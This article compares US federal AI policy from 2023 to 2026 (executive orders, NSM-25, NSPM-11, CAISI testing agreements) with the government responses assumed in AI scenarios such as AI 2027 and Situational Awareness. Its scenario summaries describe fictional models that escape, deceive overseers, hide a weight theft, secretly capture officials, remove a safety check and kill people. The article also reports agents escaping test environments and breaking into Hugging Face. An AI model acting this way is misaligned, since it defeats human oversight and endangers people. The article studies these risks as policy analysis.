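# US federal AI policy from 2023 to 2026 compared with what AI scenarios assumed

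## How the US government makes AI policy

US federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, presidential directives, agency rules, purchasing decisions and agreements with companies through which the government tries to shape how firms develop AI and how its own officials use it. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump made most of that policy between October 2023 and December 2026. Biden signed a long executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, and later issued his own orders, an action plan and a national security memorandum.

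Over roughly the same years, several writers published scenarios of advanced AI, which are dated, step-by-step stories of how the technology might unfold, offered as forecasts or illustrations. Two well-known ones are *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. A scenario's author has to decide what officials in Washington know at each step and what they do about it. If officials learn early that a company has built a dangerous system, they can restrict it, take control of it or slow the work down. If they learn late, the company's managers or a foreign rival may already have made the most important decisions. A scenario that is right about the technology can therefore still have the wrong ending if its author misjudges what the government would know or do.

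### The legal instruments

Federal officials work through six main kinds of instrument, which differ a good deal in reach and staying power.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Everyone within its terms, the president included | A later statute, or a court ruling against it |
| Executive order | The president | Mainly federal officials | A new order from any president, an act of Congress in some cases, or a court ruling |
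| National security memorandum | The president | Defence, intelligence and related agencies | As for an executive order |
| Agency rule | An agency, using power that Congress gave it | Everyone the rule covers | A new rulemaking, a court ruling or an act of Congress |
| Contract term | An agency and a supplier | The parties to the contract | Expiry, renegotiation or termination |
| Voluntary agreement | An agency and a company | Only those who choose to take part | Renegotiation or withdrawal |

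Statutes are the hardest of these instruments to undo. A small example is the federal definition of AI in title 15 of the US Code, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. Biden used it in his 2023 executive order, and Trump used it in the June 2026 memorandum that replaced Biden's national security policy on AI. Much of the authority for the other instruments also comes from statutes. The Defense Production Act of 1950, for instance, lets a president demand information from companies and direct production for national defence.

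Presidents have issued executive orders since George Washington, but neither the Constitution nor any statute defines them. According to *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Richards 2021), an order has the force of law only if the president draws on a power from Article II of the Constitution, which covers the presidency, or on one that Congress has delegated. Most orders therefore instruct officials and affect private companies only indirectly. An order can also leave out parts of the government. Biden's 2023 order excluded independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, from its definition of an agency.

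When someone challenges an order, judges often use a test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a 1952 Supreme Court case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Under this test, presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has decided otherwise.

Draft executive orders normally go first to the Office of Management and Budget, which collects comments from other agencies, often over three rounds, and then to the Justice Department, whose lawyers check that they are legal. John F. Kennedy set this procedure in a 1962 executive order. A president who skips it faces no legal penalty.

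An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but the next president can revoke it alone. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order in which George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post notices telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. When Trump returned to office, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including the 2023 AI order. Congress can cancel an order that rests on power it delegated to the president, or protect an order by writing it into statute, but the president can veto either bill. One study that Richards cites found that Congress had modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

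A national security memorandum has much the same legal force as an executive order. The substance of the president's decision determines its effect, whatever the form of the document, according to the Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*, and both kinds of directive carry over from one administration to the next. The main practical difference is secrecy. Many national security memoranda remain classified for years or decades after the administration that issued them ends, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) notes. Biden published the main text of National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but kept an annex classified. Presidents also rename the series, so Trump's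 successor to NSM-25 is called National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11).

Agency rules take longer to make and to remove. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally publish a proposal, invite public comments (typically for at least 30 days), respond to them, and then wait at least 30 more days before the final rule takes effect. The agency must follow the same steps to amend or repeal a rule, so a new president cannot repeal one just by signing an order. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, updated in July 2026, lists exemptions for guidance documents, contracts, and military or foreign affairs functions, which together cover much of what the government does about AI. Courts can strike down a rule that an agency adopted arbitrarily or without authority. Congress can overturn one by joint resolution,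 with a fast-track procedure that helps mainly in the Senate.

Contract terms affect only companies that want the government's business, but that business has grown quickly. In *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) put the potential value of federal AI contracts at $91.8 billion in 2026, up from $4.6 billion in 2024, and attributed about $90 billion to the Defense Department. Agencies had committed far less, $7.2 billion in 2026. Trump used this buying power in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). National security agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no supplier can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act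 against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

Voluntary agreements are the least demanding policy tool for everyone involved. On May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it evaluate their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes these agreements, which followed August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI has since renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

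Trump kept to the voluntary approach in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A clause in its section on new models bars reading the section as authority for compulsory licensing. A major developer can therefore decline to take part, a weakness that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. On September 29, 2026, technology executives signed an accord with the administration, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

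Officials who choose a voluntary framework can still use their other powers. In June 2026, the same month as Executive Order 14409, the administration used an export control to restrict access to one of Anthropic's models.

### The main bodies

Dozens of agencies have some part in AI policy. These six matter most for comparing the scenarios with events:

- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on technology and helps to coordinate AI policy across the agencies.
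- The Commerce Department houses both CAISI, known as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) from its creation in 2023 until 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls: legal limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad or giving foreign nationals access to them.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks; under Executive Order 14409 its director decides how strong a model's cyber abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model".
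- The Pentagon, or Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, is by far the largest federal buyer of AI and the NSA's parent department.
- The Energy Department runs national laboratories with large computers and nuclear expertise, and NSM-25 gave it the lead in assessing whether AI models add to nuclear risks.
- Congress passes statutes, controls spending and questions officials; in July 2026 it had before it one bill that would require evaluation of certain models before release, and a discussion draft that covers security testing.

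The balance among these bodies shifted away from the Commerce Department over the period. In NSM-25, Biden made AISI the main federal contact for companies that wanted their frontier models (the most capable in existence at the time) tested. Trump's commerce secretary later gave CAISI a similar role. But in Executive Order 14409, Trump put the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security jointly in charge of the new framework for frontier models. Commerce is to be consulted through NIST, the standards institute to which CAISI belongs. Biden addressed NSM-25 to 26 officials, including the commerce secretary, who was not among the 15 officials to whom Trump addressed NSPM-11.

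### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

The dates for the November and December 2025 orders come from the administration's own list, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. The entries for July 2025, March 2026 and the June 2026 export control come from *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. The last entry also uses Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

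| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | The White House issues Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. |
| August 2024 | AISI announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. |
| October 24, 2024 | The White House issues NSM-25 on AI and national security. |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110. |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan, with 103 recommendations. |
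| November 24, 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission, an AI programme led by the Energy Department. |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, directed against state AI laws. |
| March 2026 | The administration asks Congress for a national AI standard that would override some state laws. |
| May 5, 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. |
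| June 2, 2026 | The White House issues Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and cybersecurity. |
| June 5, 2026 | The White House issues NSPM-11, which replaces NSM-25. |
| June 2026 | The administration places a temporary export control on an Anthropic model. |
| September 29, 2026 | Trump makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, and technology executives sign a separate accord. |

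Biden's 2023 order and NSM-25, the memorandum he issued to carry out an instruction in it, ended more than sixteen months apart. NSM-25 was not among the 78 documents that Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. Trump instead gave the national security adviser 45 days to review all the national security memoranda issued under Biden and recommend which to rescind. Trump rescinded NSM-25 on June 5, 2026, in section 3(f) of NSPM-11. It had been in force for 88 days under Biden and 501 under Trump.

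## What the scenarios assumed about Washington

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025, ten weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. NSM-25 was still in force, AISI still had its original name, and the White House had not yet published its action plan. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI models to speed up work on the next. Its American competitors and a Chinese rival called DeepCent are a few months behind. By December 2027, in one of the two endings, OpenBrain has built superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

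AI 2027 gave its goal as "predictive accuracy" and said that its story was not a recommendation. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. They chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their median estimates, given in the notes to the scenario, fell between 2028 and 2035, so a slower arrival of AGI would not by itself count against their picture of the government. They considered the years up to 2026 much better grounded than what followed, since for those years they could extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. Little of the scenario's politics falls in that period, because the US government takes only one new step before 2027.

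### OpenBrain and the government, late 2026 to 2028

In AI 2027, the Defense Department begins in late 2026 to buy much more from OpenBrain directly, for cyber operations, data analysis and research, although its own procurement process slows the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify in a note that the deal is an "other transaction" agreement, a kind of contract exempt from most procurement rules, with a DX rating, which puts the Pentagon's orders ahead of a supplier's other work. They say they have little confidence in this form and picked it to be concrete, so the type of contract is a poor test of the scenario. The existence of a contract matters more, because officials later impose several of their main controls on OpenBrain by changing its terms.

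In AI 2027, OpenBrain is training Agent-2 in January 2027. The model can triple the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain decides not to release it yet. Only 200 people at the company and 50 government officials know what it can do, along with China's spies. None of the officials is from Congress. The White House has 15 of them, AISI has 5, and the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have 10 each.

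OpenBrain presents Agent-2 in February to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and AISI. Including AISI matched the role NSM-25 gave it. OpenBrain's managers volunteer the briefing because they think only the executive branch could stop them, and because officials might find out about Agent-2 anyway and be displeased.

The officials are most interested in hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is under way. Someone raises the idea of nationalising the company, but cabinet officials call it premature. Staff send the president a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. He listens to advisers from the technology industry, who warn that nationalisation would "kill the goose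 that lays the golden eggs", and settles for extra security requirements in the Pentagon contract.

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that neither Congress nor the courts step in because both are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and "too out of the loop". The White House can also help OpenBrain by cutting red tape, assisting with security, overriding state laws and perhaps even slowing down competitors. Congress's slowness and division are longstanding, but its ignorance in the story depends on OpenBrain keeping Agent-2 secret. If a company released a comparable model to the public, or announced its abilities, legislators would know roughly what officials knew.

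The new security terms come too late to stop Chinese agents from stealing Agent-2's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. OpenBrain detects the theft and tells the White House, which places military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. They are the first government personnel inside the company, as the briefing had led only to contract terms. The president also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage.

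By May the president and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, a model that writes code better than any human. They agree that AGI is probably close but disagree about what that implies. Most other officials, like most academics and journalists, still underestimate the pace. The Pentagon contract now requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and some AI safety sympathisers, who it fears might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the British AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only release to outside customers as deployment, so Britain learns nothing about Agent-3.

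In July the trailing American companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because the president already supports OpenBrain. OpenBrain then releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, a week after giving it to outside evaluators. One evaluator retrains it on public biological data and finds that it can guide amateurs through making a bioweapon. The government concludes that terrorists who obtained the weights might be able to destroy civilisation, but nobody in Washington blocks the release.

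The White House takes the threat fully seriously only in August, when AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic research about 25 times faster. Officials tighten chip export controls, order the company to cut more of its internet connections and wiretap its employees. They also give limited access to Agent-3 to the other members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. More drastic measures remain on paper:

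- The government could use the Defense Production Act to take the data centres of trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power would rise from 20% to 50%.
- The Pentagon prepares a plan for physical attacks on Chinese data centres.
- A smaller group considers what to do if an AI escapes human control, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system.
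- Diplomats study an arms control treaty for AI, though their superiors prefer to extend the American lead.

The Defense Production Act plan is the most relevant to policy because it uses an existing statute. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected it to be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. They suggested the government might win the executives over by bringing them into the project.

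In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo with evidence that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House responds by amending the Pentagon contract again, this time to create an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after employees protest. Even after the story is public, the president controls the company through a procurement contract, and Congress investigates without stopping anything.

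In *AI 2027*, the committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario's two endings depend on its vote. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. China's leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans favour talks, but the president refuses because OpenBrain is winning. By December, senior members of Congress, the cabinet and the military are consulting Agent-5, a model secretly loyal to Agent-4, and almost everyone with access spends hours a day with it. The scenario's summary describes the administration as too captured by the AI to shut it down, and the AI later kills everyone with a bioweapon.

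In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, two committee members vote the other way, and the committee decides 6–4 to reassess. OpenBrain's researchers find proof of Agent-4's deception and shut it down. To protect the American lead, the president carries out the shelved Defense Production Act plan in November 2027. He closes the AGI projects of the five largest trailing companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. The plan works because the companies' leaders cooperate. They accept token payments, file no lawsuits and join an enlarged committee, on which the president also sits. In December the administration tightens export controls again and requires all chips to have tamper-resistant controls, including location tracking. Congress mainly contributes payments to displaced workers. The committee ends up controlling an aligned superintelligence, which gives a few executives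 and officials power over everyone else.

AI 2027 has two endings. The race ending was written first, as the most plausible continuation, and the second was written afterward to find a path from the same starting point in which humans kept control. The government uses the Defense Production Act only in the second ending. The scenario's best guess was therefore that the government would draw up a plan to use the act but not carry it out, at least through the end of 2027.

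### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Aschenbrenner gave the government a much larger role. He published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, while Biden's executive order was in force and four months before NSM-25. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he dismissed most AI policy proposals of the time, such as licences for frontier AI systems and safety standards, as a "category error". He thought it absurd that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, and compared this to leaving the atomic bomb to a taxi app. His main claim was that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, which he called "not normative, but descriptive".

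The prediction was that in 2025 or 2026 AI would begin to outperform people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. It would also produce a frightening demonstration, perhaps by helping novices make bioweapons or by hacking critical systems on its own. The discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories might add to the alarm. Scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that AGI was close. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington would turn sombre, people in the Pentagon and in congressional briefings would ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and the government would then move fast.

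Aschenbrenner based this pattern of long neglect followed by a sudden, enormous response on two precedents. In late February 2020 few American officials took Covid seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The response to the atomic bomb took longer. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, and the government set up a committee, which gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research after months of waiting. British officials concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the Americans ignored their report for months and didn't launch a full-scale effort until December.

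The Covid response and the atomic bomb project both show that a government that starts late can still act on a huge scale. But by the time the government acted, both emergencies were hard to dispute. Covid was spreading through American cities, and the United States entered the Second World War in the same month that it committed to building the bomb. Officials considering an AGI project would have to act on a forecast, unless an AI demonstration did as much harm as an epidemic or an attack.

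Much of the rest of the chapter explains why a government project would be desirable. Aschenbrenner argued that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese intelligence, that no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon, and that competition would lead companies to neglect safety. He was not confident that the government would manage the project well, but he thought the alternative was worse. These arguments support the forecast only if officials come to accept them and can agree on what to do.

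The idea gained some official support. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, as *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes. But specialists have not reached the consensus Aschenbrenner expected. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a study based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, reports disagreement over how likely such a project is. It also suggests the Defense Production Act as a legal route, because the act may allow a president to compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires.

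Aschenbrenner expected companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, much as they had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. The result might look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or like a joint venture between cloud providers, AI labs and the government. It might or might not involve nationalisation. He thought Congress would have to appropriate trillions of dollars and provide checks and balances. He noted that Congress had not known about the original Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate should confirm the AI project's key officials.

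Such a broad description makes the forecast hard to refute. On a loose reading, a large defence contract with one laboratory, like the one in *AI 2027* in late 2026, might count as "some form" of project. A test of the forecast should look for the chapter's more definite markers: the leading laboratories merge, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site, and Congress pays for a computing cluster costing about a trillion dollars.

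Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both assumed that officials would be slow to recognize AI's importance and that national security would drive their response. They differed on who would then be in charge. In *AI 2027*, the company keeps building while the government adds guards, clearances and eventually seats on a committee. Aschenbrenner put the government "at the helm". He also treated Congress as necessary, while *AI 2027* left it almost powerless.

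### Scenarios with a different government

Government hardly appears in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote this history of the following five years on August 6, 2021, more than two years before Biden's executive order and before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chip sales to China. He wrote it one year at a time, assuming each year's events had happened before writing the next, to avoid the usual habit of choosing an ending first. He called it the most plausible story he could tell at that level of detail, but fully expected events to diverge from it quickly.

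*What 2026 looks like* mainly shows the federal government fighting a trade war. By 2024 the United States and China are in a "full-on chip battle", with export controls and tariffs, but this barely slows hardware progress. By 2026 various countries have rules against AI-generated propaganda, but they are patchy and often poorly enforced. A rule might cover Facebook but not newspapers, or advertisers but not political campaigns. The US government and many others in the West are "gears-locked", because their politicians have grown up in an information environment that AI has made more partisan and more censored.

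The 2021 scenario and *AI 2027* explain government failure differently. In the 2021 scenario, officials cannot act because public debate has broken down. In *AI 2027*, published in 2025, they can act and sometimes do, but a small circle of them holds the relevant knowledge and fears losing to China. Kokotajlo moved partway between these positions, writing in a later comment on the 2021 scenario that he had become somewhat less worried about AI propaganda but wasn't sure why. The 2021 scenario also wrongly had Kamala Harris elected president in 2024, which matters for the comparison with events because a president can revoke a predecessor's AI policies.

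Legislators do more in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. It was published on July 10, 2025, about two weeks before Trump's action plan, while NSM-25 was still in force. The paper presents the scenarios as illustrations for policymakers, not as a prediction of a single outcome. In one scenario, AI progress nearly stalls and then recovers. An American company publishes the weights of a powerful model with safeguards, which researchers remove in December 2027, and a wave of automated cyberattacks follows. In 2028, governments in the United States, the European Union and China hastily pass matching laws against publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In another scenario, a series of deepfake crises in 2027 pushes the United States towards restrictions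 on open models.

The officials in Özcan and colleagues' scenario are no wiser than those in *AI 2027*. They ignore the company's warnings until the attacks begin. But the harm comes from a published model and is visible to everyone, so legislatures have both the information and the public pressure to act. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's most dangerous models stay inside the company, and the public learns about the worst of them only through a leak.

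The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, tried a similar change itself in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). The scenario dates from the start of 2026, when NSM-25 and Trump's action plan were both in force and Trump had just signed his order against state AI laws. It explores altered assumptions: OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it, Agent-4 fights back when humans try to shut it down, and the government is "somewhat more" competent. The group kept the 2027 dates to see the effect of these changes.

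In that story a hospital network asks an AI model to update its medication software. The model knowingly removes a safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. Congress then passes a long-debated bill that requires AGI companies to give the Energy Department their frontier models' weights for national security tests. Congress also approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. In October 2027 the president orders OpenBrain and a competitor to let their best models test each other. The Energy Department presides, and CAISI is among the bodies that assess the results. The assessors find that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. In November he uses the Defense Production Act to have most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to the competitor.

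These measures go well beyond anything in the main part of *AI 2027*, but they still fail. Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and hidden the theft, so the president shuts down only the copies he knows about. The AI Futures Project made officials more capable, but their information about the AI still passes through systems that the AI can tamper with. *AI 2027* had included a note explaining why legislators do nothing. By early 2026 the same group could imagine Congress compelling companies to hand over their models within months, provided that people had died in public.

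The group's next large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), describes a delay of superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the main methods, which include slower research, more openness from AI companies and a wider spread of power among companies and countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario was a recommendation and simply assumed that the government would follow the group's advice. A different policy from Washington would therefore not make it a failed forecast.

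### Eight claims to check

The table below lists eight claims about the US government drawn from these stories. Each can be scored by calendar or by stage. Calendar scoring means checking whether an event happened by the date in the scenario. Stage scoring means checking what the government did once AI reached the ability that the scenario tied to the event, whatever the year. Most of the claims need stage scoring, since only parts of two were due by December 2026. For the claims tied to Agent-2, the stage is reached when a model triples the pace of its developer's algorithmic progress and hacks nearly as well as the best humans.

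| Claim | Source | When it happens in the scenario | Due by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Officials learn what new models can do through company briefings | *AI 2027* | February 2027, with Agent-2 | No |
| 2. The president holds back from major action on the advice of industry figures | *AI 2027* | February 2027, with Agent-2 | No |
| 3. The government's leverage over the leading company runs through a defence contract | *AI 2027* | Contracting grows in late 2026; officials use the contract for control from February 2027 | Growth in contracting only |
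| 4. Only the executive branch can stop a laboratory | Kokotajlo and Lifland | February 2027, with Agent-2 | No |
| 5. The United States tightens controls on chip exports | *What 2026 looks like*; *AI 2027* | By 2024 in the first; August 2027 in the second | First date only |
| 6. The White House may override state laws for the laboratories | Kokotajlo and Lifland | February 2027, as a favour it could do OpenBrain | No |
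| 7. Seizing computing power stays a contingency plan | *AI 2027* | Plan drawn up in August 2027; used that November in the slowdown ending only | No, though a seizure before August 2027 would contradict it |
| 8. A government AGI project begins | Situational Awareness | By 2027 or 2028, with late 2026 as the earliest date | No |

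## What officials understood about advanced AI

In *AI 2027*, most officials outside the president's circle still underestimate the pace of AI in May 2027, when AGI is probably close. Aschenbrenner also expected Washington to grasp the importance of AI late, in 2026 or 2027. These claims are easier to check if we separate three beliefs an official could hold. The simplest is that current models are already powerful, for instance at hacking. The second is that AI will automate AI research, so that each model speeds up the design of the next. The third is that people could lose control of the resulting systems. An official can hold one of these beliefs without the others. A general who knows how well a model hacks may still regard it as a tool, and a senator who expects automated research may see it mainly as a way to beat China.

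### Knowing what current models can do

Senior officials kept up best with AI's hacking abilities. By March 2026 Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). In April the company announced Project Glasswing, an attempt to head off a cybersecurity crisis. The White House then asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. By mid-May the latest models had "spooked" leaders across the government, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), but they disagreed about how to respond, and early talk of federal safety reviews had slowed. The executive order Trump signed in June focused on cyber abilities, reflecting the same concern.

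This resembles *AI 2027*, in which the officials briefed on Agent-2 are most interested in hacking. That briefing takes place in February 2027, about nine months after real officials became alarmed. Anthropic had also announced Mythos publicly, so any member of Congress could read about it, whereas only a few dozen officials in the scenario know what Agent-2 can do.

Officials found it harder to follow events inside the companies. OpenAI's agents began escaping their test environments in May 2026, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not disclose its part until late July. By then, Hugging Face had detected the break-in and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *AI 2027*,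 by contrast, officials learn about dangerous models when the developer briefs them.

### Expecting AI to automate AI research

Some officials began to expect AGI well before the scenarios assumed Washington would. In NSM-25, in October 2024, Biden told AISI to test whether frontier models could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose 12 members are chosen by congressional leaders, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, and asked for AI to get a DX rating, the priority status that OpenBrain's contract has in *AI 2027*. However, the commission only advises Congress, and it treated AGI as something to acquire before China did.

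Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI, gave an interview to Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* in March 2025, six weeks after leaving office and a month before *AI 2027* came out. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit systems that were likely to arrive within a couple of years, probably during Trump's presidency. An official at the centre of AI policy had therefore expected such systems on roughly the scenario's timeline while in government, two years before the president in the scenario does.

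The Trump administration's advisers took a different view. In August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", wrote on X that "doomer" predictions had been wrong. He said the doomers had expected one leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He pointed out that the best models had similar test scores and that companies kept overtaking one another. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, wrote that month that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and had now effectively been proven wrong.

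Sacks's evidence counted against one company pulling far ahead of the others, an important feature of *AI 2027*. It had less bearing on whether AI would automate research, because several companies could automate their research at about the same time and stay close together, as in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario. Krishnan's conclusion was also stronger than his evidence allowed. One disappointing model was weak evidence about the following two years, and *AI 2027* did not have AGI arriving before 2027.

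Nolan reports that in June 2026 Anthropic published research arguing that Claude was already writing most of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that the world lacked tools to control the pace of AI development if it kept accelerating. Sacks, who had left the White House, was still warning against heavy regulation that month. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said that an "FDA for AI", which would approve models the way the FDA approves drugs, could lose the US its lead of six to nine months over China.

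### Taking loss of control seriously

Officials wrote the possibility of losing control of AI into federal policy as early as October 2023. Biden's executive order defined the models it covered by their dangerous abilities, which included helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and evading human control or oversight through deception. The drafters knew of the concern about losing control, but the definition doesn't show how likely they thought it was.

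Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read Kokotajlo's paper, a detailed account of how control of AI might be lost. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI. He had been more upbeat that February, when he told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety.

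A few members of Congress went further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Energy Department test advanced models, partly to help Congress judge whether AI might escape human control or become superintelligent. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues, Representative Brad Sherman held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the chambers of Congress in January 2026. The book, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. These members knew the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous, though they had no power to direct a laboratory.

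President Trump often talks about superintelligence, but mostly as a name for AI in general. On September 22, 2026, he told the United Nations that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", and promised to encourage the technology and not rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). The order he signed a week later binds only federal agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*). On November 5 he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)" and would work with states that wanted to get rich "by having them" (Porter, 2026, *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*). By "them" he seems to have meant data centres, which voters in several states had just turned against.

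Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, argues that Trump has adopted the language of technologists who expect AI to exceed human abilities. The phrase may have come from them, but Trump uses "SI" for data centres and for all the AI that agencies already use, so his use of the term does not amount to a prediction of machines smarter than people.

Trump's remarks about AI's dangers are better evidence. On September 14 he wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that a "sick" conspiracy lay behind the warnings, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). A former Anthropic safety researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just warned that AI could cause human extinction, and several chief executives had called for slower development. One of them, Anthropic's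 Dario Amodei, also wanted outside audits and international guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. A week later Trump dismissed the idea that robots would soon attack people, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

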